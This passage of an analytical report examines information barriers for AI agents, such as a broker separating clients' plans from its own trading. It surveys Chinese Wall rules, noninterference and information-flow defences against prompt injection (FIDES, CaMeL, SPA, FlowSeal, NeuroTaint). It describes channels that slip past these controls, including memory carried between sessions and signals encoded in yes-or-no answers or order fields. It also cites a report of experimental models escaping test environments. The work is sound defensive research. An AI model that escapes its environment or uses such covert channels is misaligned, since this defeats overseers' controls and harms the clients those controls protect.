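A barrier could remove some of these details. Many journals hide authors' names and affiliations from reviewers, and software could do the same for an agent that judges papers. Sales figures are harder to classify, because popularity is sometimes evidence of quality. A candidate's past employers can sway an agent unfairly, but listing them is also one of a CV's main purposes. An agent has to read the options to choose between them, so the remedy has to change how it weighs what it reads. When GPT-4o's instructions included a warning, the popularity claim lowered its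 accuracy by 8.5 points instead of 19.5.

Whoever controls a product listing can use it to bring a conflict of interest past an information barrier. Suppose a shopping platform withholds its commission schedule from its advising agent, but awards a "popular choice" badge mainly to products that earn it high commissions. The agent treats the badge as a fact about the product and recommends accordingly. The platform's preference then reaches the agent as ordinary product data, even though the agent's context contains no commission figures and no instruction to favour those products.

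Whichever agent places the client's order must also know its size, so the broker can only limit what else that agent can do, for example by denying it access to the broker's own trading account.

### What ignorance of commissions would achieve

It is surprisingly hard to find an experiment that measures how much difference it makes to hide commissions from an agent.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) comes closest. A small Qwen model played an online travel agent selling for commission and wrote messages recommending travel packages. A second model played the traveller and rated how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent each message made the package seem. A fixed formula subtracted the package's price from its value to the traveller, then adjusted the result based on these ratings. The traveller accepted if the total was high enough. In the main test, the message could raise or lower the total by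 at most 5 per cent of the traveller's budget, or $100 on a $2,000 budget.

Liu then replaced each sales message with a plain list of the package's specifications and compared the decisions in 143 borderline cases, where a message could plausibly change the decision. With a larger Qwen model as the traveller, the sales messages produced a net 11 more acceptances than the lists, or 7.69 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B they produced five more, or 3.50 points, which could have been chance. In a larger set of 270 cases, the increase for Llama was 2.96 points, which was statistically significant.

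The effect would presumably be smaller among ordinary customers, most of whom are not on the borderline. A more serious limitation is that the comparison changed both what the model knew and the kind of text it was judged on. The sales messages came from a model that knew about commissions, but good sales prose may persuade better than a list of specifications even when its writer doesn't know about them. To isolate the effect of knowledge, an experimenter would need to compare two sales messages, one written with the commission schedule in the context and one without.

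Liu also used models in place of travellers, but there is evidence that people are easy to steer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly making a fifth of the books sponsored. Liu reports that people chose sponsored books 22.4 per cent of the time with the search engine and 61.2 per cent with the chatbot, and that most did not notice the steering. Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, the books' quality can't explain the difference.

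Without a cleaner experiment, the case for hiding commissions from an advising agent rests mostly on logic, and it is weak if the deployer wants biased advice. The deployer can train the bias into the model, which is less visible than an instruction naming the favoured fund. If funds with high fees tend to pay higher commissions, a model rewarded for revenue can learn to favour high-fee funds without any information about commissions, and the fees can't be hidden too because the model needs them to advise anyone.

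Hiding commissions from an AI adviser also prevents it from disclosing them to the client. Even models that were told about sponsorships left them out of most replies. A broker that builds this barrier would therefore need separate software, with access to the commissions, to add the disclosure to the advice before the client reads it.

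## Rules for what each role may read and write

A broker that hides commission data from its advising agent but shares it with other software needs a rule that a computer can apply to every data request. In 1989, Brewer and Nash proposed such a rule for financial firms in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. They modelled it on an analyst who may advise an oil company and a bank at the same time, but not two competing oil companies. An exact rule also had legal value, because a British firm that could show it had enforced its information barrier had a defence against some insider-dealing charges.

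### Three companies and two consultants

The policy organizes data into three levels. An object is a file about one company, a company dataset holds all the objects about that company, and a conflict-of-interest class holds the datasets of companies that compete. For example, if a consulting firm keeps data on two rival oil companies, Oil A and Oil B, and on one bank, it has three datasets in two classes, one for oil and one for banking.

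Whether a consultant may read an object depends on what she has read before:

- **Read rule:** she may read an object if each object she has already read either comes from the same dataset or belongs to a different class.
- **Write rule:** she may write to an object if the read rule gives her access to it and everything she has read comes from that object's dataset or is sanitised.

Sanitised data are figures disguised so that nobody can tell which company they came from, and anyone may read them. Two consultants, Ana and Ben, make the following requests in order.

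| Step | Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana reads Oil A's file | Allowed | She has read nothing yet |
| 2 | Ana reads the bank's file | Allowed | The bank is in a different class |
| 3 | Ana reads Oil B's file | Refused | She has read a rival's file |
| 4 | Ben reads Oil B's file, then the bank's | Allowed | The two are in different classes |
| 5 | Ana writes to the bank's file | Refused | She has read Oil A's file |
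| 6 | Ana writes to Oil A's file | Refused | She has read the bank's file |
| 7 | Ben reads sanitised figures for the oil industry | Allowed | Anyone may |

The refusal at step 5 prevents an indirect leak. If Ana could copy Oil A's drilling results into the bank's file, Ben could read them there while working for Oil B, and neither consultant would have broken the read rule.

Brewer and Nash assumed that sanitising works, though they noted that it takes enough data to stop people working backwards. An average of Oil A's and Oil B's profits would not be safe, because Ana knows one figure and could calculate the other. The rules also don't specify who does the sanitising. Nobody who has read Oil A's file may write to the sanitised dataset, so the firm has to trust some person or program that the rules don't cover.

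The read rule also requires a firm to have at least as many people as there are companies in its largest class, and even that may not be enough. Brewer and Nash imagine five analysts who cover five car makers and all choose the same oil company, which leaves nobody free to open its rival's file. This would be a much smaller problem for a deployer of AI agents, since starting another agent is cheaper than hiring another analyst.

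### Separating a person from her programs

Under the write rule, a consultant who has read two companies' files can no longer write anything, as Sandhu (1992) pointed out in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*. Ana could write to Oil A's file after step 1 but not after step 2. Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, draw attention to this loss of write access, which the original paper left implicit. They tightened some of the definitions and then had a computer check proofs of all the original theorems. They also mention a Unix version of the policy that replaced the write rule with a different mechanism.

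Sandhu solved this by distinguishing a person from the processes (running programs) that act for her. Each person has a label with one entry for each conflict class. Ana's label starts as [none, none], becomes [Oil A, none] when she reads Oil A's file, and becomes [Oil A, Bank] after she reads the bank's. Companies can be added to her label but never removed, and it can never contain two rivals. When she logs in, she picks a label for that session using only companies in her own label, and the session's label stays fixed until she logs out. A session can read an object only if the session's label includes every company in the object's label. It can write to an object only if the object's label includes every company in the session's label.

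So Ana can log in as [Oil A, none] in the morning and update Oil A's file, then log in as [none, Bank] in the afternoon and update the bank's. No program running in the afternoon session can copy Oil A's drilling results, because it can't read them. If she needs both files open at once, she can log in as [Oil A, Bank], but then she can write only to objects that carry both names, and Ben can't open those.

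These labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a smallest label that covers both. For two rivals, that is a top label that the system gives to no one. Sandhu used this lattice to answer Brewer and Nash, who claimed that Bell-LaPadula, the standard military model of secrecy, could not express their policy because military clearances keep no history. For example, if Ben falls ill, a colleague with clearance for Oil A can replace him only if she hasn't yet opened Oil A's file. A label that grows as she reads records whether she has.

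The lattice protects against a malicious program running with Ana's permissions, but not against Ana herself. She could telephone Ben, and Sandhu thought a computer system could do nothing about that. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) relaxed the write rule in another way, by adding new conflicts between datasets as information moves.

### An agent with many sessions

Like the program, an AI agent can start each session with only what the deployer's software puts in its context, but like the consultant, it chooses what to read next. Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that older access rules assumed trusted code fixed the requests, whereas an agent decides what to request as it works. Under the Brewer-Nash rules, an agent that opened the wrong file could lose access it needs to do its job. Sandhu's fixed labels seem a better fit, because the software sets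 the limits when the session starts and refuses anything outside them. They would also limit the damage if a planted instruction in an email misled the agent, much as they limit the damage from an infected program.

Software can restrict access more strictly than an office can. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) observes that an agent without access to a document cannot consult it, whatever the agent's instructions or incentives. But this prevents only direct access, and Ben could have learned Oil A's secrets without opening Oil A's file.

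When one agent runs many sessions, whoever writes the rules must decide whether to track reading history by agent or by session. Brewer and Nash warned against treating each pairing of a user and a process as a separate reader, since a user could then read two rivals' files by opening them in different programs. An agent can evade the rules in the same way if information carries over between sessions. Suppose a session of the broker's assistant reads a client's plan and saves a note to stored memory. A new session with an empty history then loads the note and trades for the broker. Unless the note carries the plan's label, neither session appears to have broken a rule.

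The history should therefore attach to whatever persists, including stored memory, shared files, and any employee who opens sessions on both sides. If a session leaves nothing behind, its history can end when the session does. One model could then work for Oil A in one session and Oil B in another. A bank couldn't safely ask a human consultant to do the same. This assumes that the deployer hasn't trained the model on clients' conversations. Sandhu wrote that a consultant who arrives with secrets from an earlier job should start with a label that reflects them, and a model trained on clients' conversations would need one too.

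*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate context for each task and each principal (the person or firm the agent acts for) where applicable. Some newer systems also carry restrictions from one task to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) mentions one, GAAP, that keeps a history of disclosures, and *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes another that stores an agent's results with their security labels.

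### Noninterference

A secret can affect someone who never reads a file containing it. When Citigroup's managers told a trader to stop buying Patrick shares, he opened no forbidden files, but the order itself was a hint. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a stricter standard that covers such cases. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can see.

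Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a compact version. Let α be the full sequence of actions that everyone takes in the system. Let purge(α) be the same sequence with the first group's actions deleted, and let *a* be any action by the second group. Noninterference holds if, for every α and *a*:

output(run(α), *a*) = output(run(purge(α)), *a*)

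For the broker's assistant, this means replaying the same morning twice, with and without the client's conversation about selling 200,000 shares. The agent that trades for the broker must get identical answers to all its queries both times. Citigroup would have failed this test, because without the secret bid there would have been no order to stop buying. A bank also fails if it cuts a trading limit because of what a borrower told its loan officer.

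Rushby preferred noninterference to access rules because a system can obey an access rule while defeating its purpose. But noninterference is harder to check. It compares two runs, so a record of a single run can't establish it, and testers have to repeat a task with and without the secret. The definition assumes a machine that always responds the same way to the same inputs. Language models usually don't, so a tester would have to compare how often each response occurs. Goguen and Meseguer also excluded secrets that people infer from information they are allowed to have.

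### Adapting the rules to the broker's assistant

Brewer and Nash designed their rules to keep rival clients' secrets apart. The broker has to separate two uses of one client's facts, but the rules can still help if the broker treats itself as the client's rival. One dataset holds the client's intentions, such as the plan to sell 200,000 shares, the reasons and the timing. The other holds the broker's positions, including its own 300,000 shares, its trading plans and its commissions. A session that has read either dataset can't read the other. This restriction guards against both misuse of the client's plan and advice biased by the broker's holdings.

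The executing role needs two sessions, one to place the client's orders and another to trade for the broker. American brokers already have a reason to separate the two. FINRA's *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders* has a "no-knowledge exception" for listed shares, which lets one trading unit keep trading for the firm if effective controls keep it from learning about customer orders that another unit holds.

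Conflict classes are too crude for this purpose. Every client's plan to trade a share conflicts with the broker's position in it, so the rules would put all those clients in one class and treat them as rivals. That is often right, since the broker could also sell ahead on behalf of a favoured client. But a married couple with separate accounts may want one assistant to see both their plans. As Capozucca and colleagues recount, Lin argued in 1989 that two parties can each conflict with a third without conflicting with each other. The broker should therefore list conflicting pairs of datasets instead of sorting datasets into classes.

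| Session | May read | May write to |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The client's intentions, public data | The client's file, a draft order |
| Client's orders | The released order, public data | The market, for this client's account only |
| Broker's trading | The broker's positions, public data | The market, for the broker's account only |

The second row breaks the write rule because sending an order to an exchange puts information where outsiders can see it, and a session that has read a client's secrets may not write to public data. Sandhu's labels also forbid it. If either version were applied literally, the client would get honest advice but the 200,000 shares would go unsold.

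The broker therefore needs declassification, a deliberate release of a restricted fact under a fixed rule. Rushby's main subject was policies of this kind, where information may pass from one part of a system to another only through a named intermediary. The broker's policy could be a chain:

adviser → release step → client's orders → market → broker's trading

Each part may affect the next one directly, but may affect later parts only through those in between. The broker's trading agent can then learn of the client's sale from the fall in price, as every other trader does, but not from the adviser. Ordinary noninterference would forbid the agent from learning of it even through the price, because the sale moves the price and the agent can see the price.

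Rushby treats what the intermediary should let through as a separate problem. For a share sale, a form might need only five fields: the share, whether to buy or sell, the quantity, the lowest acceptable price and the deadline. This leaves out the client's reasons and other holdings. The broker could also release 20,000 shares at a time to hide the total, but the program that split the order would still have access to the total, and a run of similar orders would reveal as much as the trades in Virtu's database.

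The session that places the order has to read it, so the broker has to restrict where that session writes. The session must have no access to the broker's trading account and must not add to any file that the broker's trading session reads. A note in a shared market commentary that heavy selling is likely on Thursday would leak the plan, just as Ana's entry in the bank's file would have leaked Oil A's results.

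Some legitimate business requires access to both datasets at once. For example, the broker might offer to buy all 200,000 shares itself, and would have to consider both the client's order and its own position to set a price. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-52* permits trading ahead of a large customer order when the purpose is to fill that order and the customer has authorised it. The software equivalent would be a wall-crossing, in which the client approves a new session that can read both datasets but make only that trade. Sandhu's lattice has no label for such a session, so the broker would have to add it as an exception, along with any risk manager above the wall.

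When a barrier has several exceptions, it is hard to tell from a list of permitted actions whether it held. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes one agent that may read a deal room containing inside information and another that may send messages to a trading desk. Every action is permitted, and a plain log can't show whether a message contained something derived from the deal room. The broker's release form has the same weakness, because an adviser could use an odd deadline or quantity as a signal. To investigate, the broker would need a record of which data went into each field, which software can only make while the agent is running.

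## Tracking information while an agent runs

A session that starts with less information can leak less, and the broker has less to record. The simplest barrier therefore gives each role its own context, memory and login. In the broker's assistant, the adviser and the trader for the broker's account would run as separate sessions, perhaps on the same model. Ordinary software assembles each session's context before the model runs, and the adviser saves its notes to a store that the trading session has no password for. If the trading session requests a client's file, the database checks the login and denies the request, whatever reason the model gives. Virtu could not have enforced this rule while practically everyone at the firm shared two passwords.

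Running both roles in one session, with a written instruction not to use clients' plans when trading for the firm, would be cheaper but less reliable than separating them. The instruction works only if the model notices that it applies and then follows it, which in the insider-trading tests could depend on something as trivial as the employer's name. The broker would also find it much harder to prove that the model ignored a plan it had received than to show from a log that a separate trading session never received it. Even proof that the model ignored the plan might not help, because awareness of it may be enough for liability under Rule 10b5-1.

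Withholding a fact from a session works only if the session doesn't need it. The adviser has to know the client's plan, and it also needs tools, such as a search engine and a way to pass on the order. Any of these tools could leak the plan. A login can't prevent this when the same session is entitled to both the plan and the tools, so the broker needs a control that tracks the data as it moves.

### Labels and checks

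Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through every step, and blocks actions that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a version for AI agents developed at Microsoft. A language model can't run a tool by itself. It writes a request, which the program around it either carries out or blocks. FIDES makes its checks in that program.

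Each piece of data arrives with a label that lists who may read it and records whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both can read the result, and the result counts as trusted only if both sources are. The context's label combines the labels of everything in it.

FIDES gives anything the model writes the context's label, because it can't determine which parts of the context the model used. This is safe, but once a secret is in the context, even an unrelated message carries the secret's restrictions.

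FIDES checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. One rule permits an action with real consequences only if the model chose it in a trusted context. Another permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

With these rules alone, an agent that opened one restricted file could soon do little. So FIDES can keep data out of the context when their label is stricter than the context's. It stores the data in a hidden variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when the tool runs. The model can also inspect the variable, but then the context takes on the stricter label.

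Suppose the broker uses FIDES for its adviser. The broker labels the client's plan as readable only by the client and the session that places client orders. It labels its own positions as readable only by its trading session. The client asks how to sell the 200,000 shares and wants the assistant to place the order once they have agreed on a method.

| Step | What the adviser does | Result | Reason |
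|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the client's message | Only the client and the order session may now read what it writes | The context takes the message's label |
| 2 | Looks up the share's usual trading volume in the firm's copy of public data | Allowed, with no change to the label | Anyone may read the figures |
| 3 | Searches the web for news of the company | Refused | The search engine may not read text written in this context |
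| 4 | Opens an article from a stored news feed | Text hidden in a variable | The source is untrusted |
| 5 | Opens the broker's positions | Figures hidden in a variable | Neither the client nor the order session may read them |
| 6 | Adds a line to the firm's market commentary | Refused | The trading session reads the commentary |
| 7 | Sends the agreed order to the order session | Allowed | The order session may read it, and the context is still trusted |

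The broker would have to change two of FIDES's usual settings, which Costa and colleagues say a deployer can do. FIDES normally labels the user's messages as public, which would let the client's plan go anywhere. It also treats replies to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. If the adviser inspected the broker's positions at step 5, it could no longer send the order, but it could still tell the client to wait until next week. A broker worried about biased advice would therefore need to check replies too.

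### One model plans and another reads

The adviser may still need something from the article at step 4, such as whether the company reports its results this week. FIDES gets it with a two-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planner, which can call tools, doesn't read untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined reader, which has no tools and whose answer the planner can restrict to a fixed form, such as yes or no.

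A planted instruction can't do much through a yes-or-no answer. FIDES includes the type of answer in its label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from a source whose free text it would block. A policy that allows yes-or-no answers about secrets should also count the questions, because eighteen answers are enough to identify any whole number up to 262,143, which would cover the exact size of the client's order.

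CaMeL, another system from 2025, applies the two-model pattern more strictly. As Girrens and Wang explain, its planner turns the user's request into a program before it has any results from tools, and nothing the reader model finds can change that program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy on which values it accepts. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the drawback of this design is that the plan can't depend on what the tools return. In FIDES, the planner can look at the data, but it is then subject to restrictions.

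Hidden variables could also reduce how much information the order session's model needs. The planner could pass the number of shares from the client's form to the exchange without reading it, and ordinary code could split the order into pieces. Because the model would never receive the number, it could not repeat it elsewhere.

The reader's answers can still be wrong under this pattern. Costa and colleagues describe an email whose instruction makes the reader return an empty summary. The planner then passes on the empty summary, and no check fails.

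### How strict labels stop useful work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. A plain agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted instructions, while an agent with label checks carried out none. The checks also stopped the agent from doing much of its assigned work when nobody was attacking, as this table of completed tasks shows.

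| Tasks | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data let the agent complete some of the lost tasks, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Other tasks failed because the policy worked as designed. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

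Kolluri and colleagues say such defences reduce task completion by up to 30 per cent, but they object to how earlier studies measured this. Those studies counted only the tasks the protected agent finished alone, and compared it with an unprotected agent that, in practice, would need a person to approve its risky actions. Kolluri's team therefore counted approvals as well. The figures below are for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, where the unprotected agent needs approval for every consequential action and the protected agents need it only for actions that fail a check.

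| Agent | Tasks finished with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Plain agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia, the team's extension of FIDES, gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can look for a permitted route instead of having actions refused. It also lets the planner ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten errands, the user can approve the email once instead of each action separately. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent compared with 75.7 per cent).

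Label checks look much better when approvals are counted. The comparison seems fair for agents that would otherwise ask before every purchase, but it assumes that people read what they approve.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar one-off approval for releasing secrets, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Under their approach, someone would have to approve each message that would share the client's plan with anyone not permitted to read it. The client or a compliance officer could reasonably make that decision, but someone on the broker's trading desk would have a motive to approve.

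### Agents that remember earlier requests

Labels are of little use if they disappear when a conversation ends. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains a criminal's account number, the agent pays the criminal, even though Tuesday's request was innocent. A client's plan could cross a barrier through saved notes in the same way.

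Their system, SPA, saves each result with its label. When a new request arrives, the planner receives only a description of each saved result: its format, why the agent produced it, and what it represents. From these descriptions the planner writes one complete plan. A checker then follows the labels through every step of the plan before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, SPA abandons the request and doesn't tell the planner why, so nobody can keep adjusting a plan until it passes. (Prudentia takes the opposite approach and tells its planner the rules.)

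SPA also labels steps that depend on a client's information. Suppose a plan says that if a client intends to sell a share, the agent should cut the trading desk's limit for that share. The new limit contains nothing the client wrote, but the step depends on the client's intention, so it takes the client's label and the checker rejects it. A German bank's risk managers might have passed on a borrower's bad news in this way, without telling anyone. The checker can catch the step only because the plan states the condition. If the model had used the client's intention to decide what to put in the plan, the plan would contain no condition to check.

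The descriptions can also reveal secrets. SPA's planner receives them along with earlier requests, which is fine when one user owns all the information. At a broker, however, a request to sell 200,000 shares is itself secret, and so is a description such as "client's order to sell". The clients and the broker's trading desk would therefore still need separate stores.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. Turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent, and from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent on a version of the same tasks spread over several requests. Planted instructions rarely succeeded even without the checks (0.4 per cent of attacks on the original tasks), because the planner never receives what the tools return. The checks therefore prevented very little on this benchmark, though its attacks barely test whether a saved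 result can cause harm later. With the checks on, the agent retrieved saved results in 89.9 per cent of the cases where a later request needed them.

### Influence that labels miss

FIDES provides a weaker guarantee than noninterference, which requires that changing a secret changes nothing the other side can observe. FIDES controls where data go, but someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as impractical because an agent that had read anything confidential could hardly use a tool with publicly visible effects afterwards.

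*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool for finding influence of this kind from the agent's log after it has finished running. It looks for content the agent reworded, data that changed the agent's choice of action without appearing in it, and facts the agent saved in one session and used in another. In one of the paper's cases, an agent stores a confidential sales forecast and writes it into a report three days later. A tracker that restarts with each session would have no record of where the forecast came from.

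To detect whether suspect data changed an agent's decision, NeuroTaint gives a second model the agent's history with that data replaced by something bland, such as a note that a search found nothing. The second model predicts whether the agent would have taken the same action and estimates its own confidence in that prediction. This resembles the replay test for noninterference, but NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent.

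Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES, used as a detector, found 108 and raised 106. The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because it was designed to block actions. It raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect the set-up more than any weakness in labels. As Costa and colleagues describe it, FIDES also shouldn't lose track of a reworded secret, because everything the model writes takes the context's label. The changed decisions and the facts carried between sessions are the more convincing gaps.

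A broker could use an audit like this much as a bank uses trade surveillance. It can't stop a trade, but it adds only about a quarter of a second for each unit of the agent's work. It needs a full log of what the agent read, did and wrote while reasoning, and whoever runs it has to be above the wall.

### Enforcement in code

NeuroTaint compares meanings after the fact, while *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) compares them before a message is sent. The researchers studied personal assistants that hold someone's private records while outsiders try to persuade the assistants to reveal them. They argue that a model can't reliably guard a secret by following written rules, because the outsider writes part of the text in which the model has to apply those rules.

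The FlowSeal defence puts code between the agent and its tools. The owner, or software acting for the owner, registers the sensitive records in advance. The code notes which records the agent has read and holds every outgoing message to a recipient whom the owner hasn't authorised. The code then sends the message and the relevant records to a separate model, which receives none of the conversation and answers with one word, "safe" or "blocked". The agent also gets written guidance on how to ask for permission, but the code runs whether or not the agent follows that guidance.

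In one set of attacks, an agent with elaborate written rules leaked 52.2 per cent of the sensitive items, and an agent with FlowSeal leaked 0.5 per cent. Shim and colleagues then removed or altered one part at a time.

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without the written guidance | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the code that intercepts messages | 28.4% | 81.2% |
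| Checker replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The results support enforcement in code, but they also show that it depends heavily on the checker's ability to tell harmless messages from leaks. The checker is a language model and can miss a leak that has been paraphrased. The complete system was also too cautious when disclosure was right. In tests where the owner would agree if asked, it delivered 32.7 per cent of the requested items, while agents with other defences delivered between 61 and 86 per cent. It also asked for consent less often than they did.

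FIDES checks each tool call in code, as does the design by Shim and colleagues, who mistakenly write that FIDES leaves its enforcement to the language model.

### Attackers and conflicts of interest

Almost all of this work tested agents against attackers who planted instructions in an email or web page, or against outsiders trying to extract secrets. None of these studies tested an agent whose deployer stood to gain from a leak.

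The difference affects which rules a broker needs. In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, an agent could send a message if the recipients were allowed to read it, or if the agent had decided to send it in a trusted context. The second condition is sensible against attackers, because if no untrusted text has reached the planner, the user presumably wanted the message sent. But in the broker's case, the client's message and the broker's instructions are both trusted, so the adviser could send the client's plan straight to the trading desk under this policy. The broker therefore has to apply the recipient rule to every message, as the seven-step example assumes.

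Nobody has measured how much work a barrier around clients' plans would stop. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, it hid data because it was untrusted, never because it was secret. SPA always checks both trust and secrecy, but most of its refusals came from the trust check. The completion rates therefore mostly reflect the effect of distrusting outside text, and a barrier around clients' plans might stop more work or less.

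The broker also writes the labels. If it lists its trading session as a permitted reader of clients' plans, the software will deliver the plans to that session, as the policy allows. An outside auditor would therefore have to examine the labels and policies as well as the log.

### What firms do now

The controls that firms describe in public mostly limit what an agent can access and do, and few appear to use labels that follow the data. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, runs read-only tools without asking but needs the user's approval for others. That setting restricts what the assistant does but not how it uses what it has read.

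Law firms already keep lists of which lawyers may not see which clients' files, and they need their AI agents to follow these lists too. In *Agents and Ethical Walls*, a post for the legal AI company Harvey, Pereyra (2026) argues that an agent breaches a wall as soon as it opens a forbidden document, even if no lawyer sees the result. An agent can also read hundreds of documents in minutes, too many for a supervisor to follow. Pereyra recommends limiting each agent to one client matter rather than giving it access to everything its lawyer may open. Pereyra also says that many document systems grant access when permission is unclear and leave the question for later review, whereas an agent should skip the document and report the uncertainty.

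Harvey says its product takes its walls from the firm's existing conflict and document systems and enforces them when an agent retrieves documents, builds its context and produces output. The vendor's post gives no test results to support these claims. The design is sensible and close to Sandhu's fixed session labels, but a buyer would want to know how often the walls fail and how much permitted material the agents skip.

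Several banks have tightened their controls for a different reason. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that they were reacting to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. The banks now give their own agents fewer credentials, keep them away from critical systems, passwords and records, and limit how long they can run. Some of these controls would also work as an information barrier, since a bank that manages each agent's credentials can deny one agent access to another's files. But the banks say they are worried about agents exceeding their permissions, and an agent permitted both to read clients' orders and to trade for the bank could misuse the orders while staying within its permissions.

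## What leaks through hand-offs, shared memory and coordinators

An agent can leak a client's orders by passing on its work, without breaking a rule. Advice has to cross the barrier to be carried out, and it reveals something about the reasons behind it. When the adviser in the broker's assistant tells another session to sell a client's shares, that session learns that the client wants to sell. The broker can only limit what else the message contains, who receives it and what they can do with it.

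### How much a hand-off can carry

A hand-off is a message in which the advising role tells the executing role what to do, or the reverse. Information theory measures its capacity in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and a message chosen from *n* possibilities carries at most log₂ *n* bits on average. A recommendation to buy, hold or sell therefore carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits on average.

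A single word can reveal the direction of a client's confidential trade. Suppose the adviser posts a one-word rating of each share where the broker's trading session can read it. If a client's plan to sell changes the rating from "hold" to "sell", the trading session can sell first. This front-running can be profitable even if the session has no information about the size of the client's order.

The average can also understate how much a single message reveals. If the adviser posts "hold" 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two words 5 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.57 bits. But a rare word such as "sell" carries 4.3 bits, and these rare messages matter most to a front-runner.

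Information accumulates over repeated hand-offs. Ten daily recommendations can carry up to 15.8 bits, although a view that never changes adds little after the first day. A single order carries more than that, even on the five-field form the broker uses to leave out the client's reasons. The numbers of possible values below are illustrative.

| Field | Possible values | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
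| Share | 4,000 listed companies | 12.0 |
| Buy or sell | 2 | 1.0 |
| Quantity | 10,000 (hundreds of shares, up to a million) | 13.3 |
| Lowest acceptable price | 500 (cents, within a $5 range) | 9.0 |
| Deadline | 5 trading days | 2.3 |
| Whole form | | 37.6 |

The broker could drop the price and fix the deadline, which would save about 11 bits. But whoever sells the shares has to know which ones and how many. Counting bits is useful mainly for messages that reach a session with a conflict of interest, where even one bit may reveal too much.

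### Messages that contain more than the task needs

Language models that write their own hand-offs include far more than a five-field form would. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave a coordinator and a worker 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private facts, of which the agents needed three. The study counted a leak whenever an unneeded fact appeared. It used five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also ran each task with a single agent for comparison.

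| Where an unneeded private fact appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | None sent | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None used | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final answers but increased them in the system as a whole. In 41.7 per cent of the two-agent runs, the final answer leaked nothing but a message or the shared memory did. An audit of final answers would miss about three-fifths of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7 per cent as the share of violations such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

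The usual defences did little to stop leaks in internal messages. In a smaller test without attackers, an instruction to protect privacy cut leaks in final answers from 48 to 19 per cent of runs, but internal leaks only from 31 to 29 per cent. A filter on the final answer cut leaks there to 1 per cent but left internal leaks unchanged. Filters that look for set patterns, such as account numbers, would miss most leaks. In 82 per cent of the leaks that the researchers classified, the model had reworded the fact, for example by writing that an account balance "exceeds $50,000".

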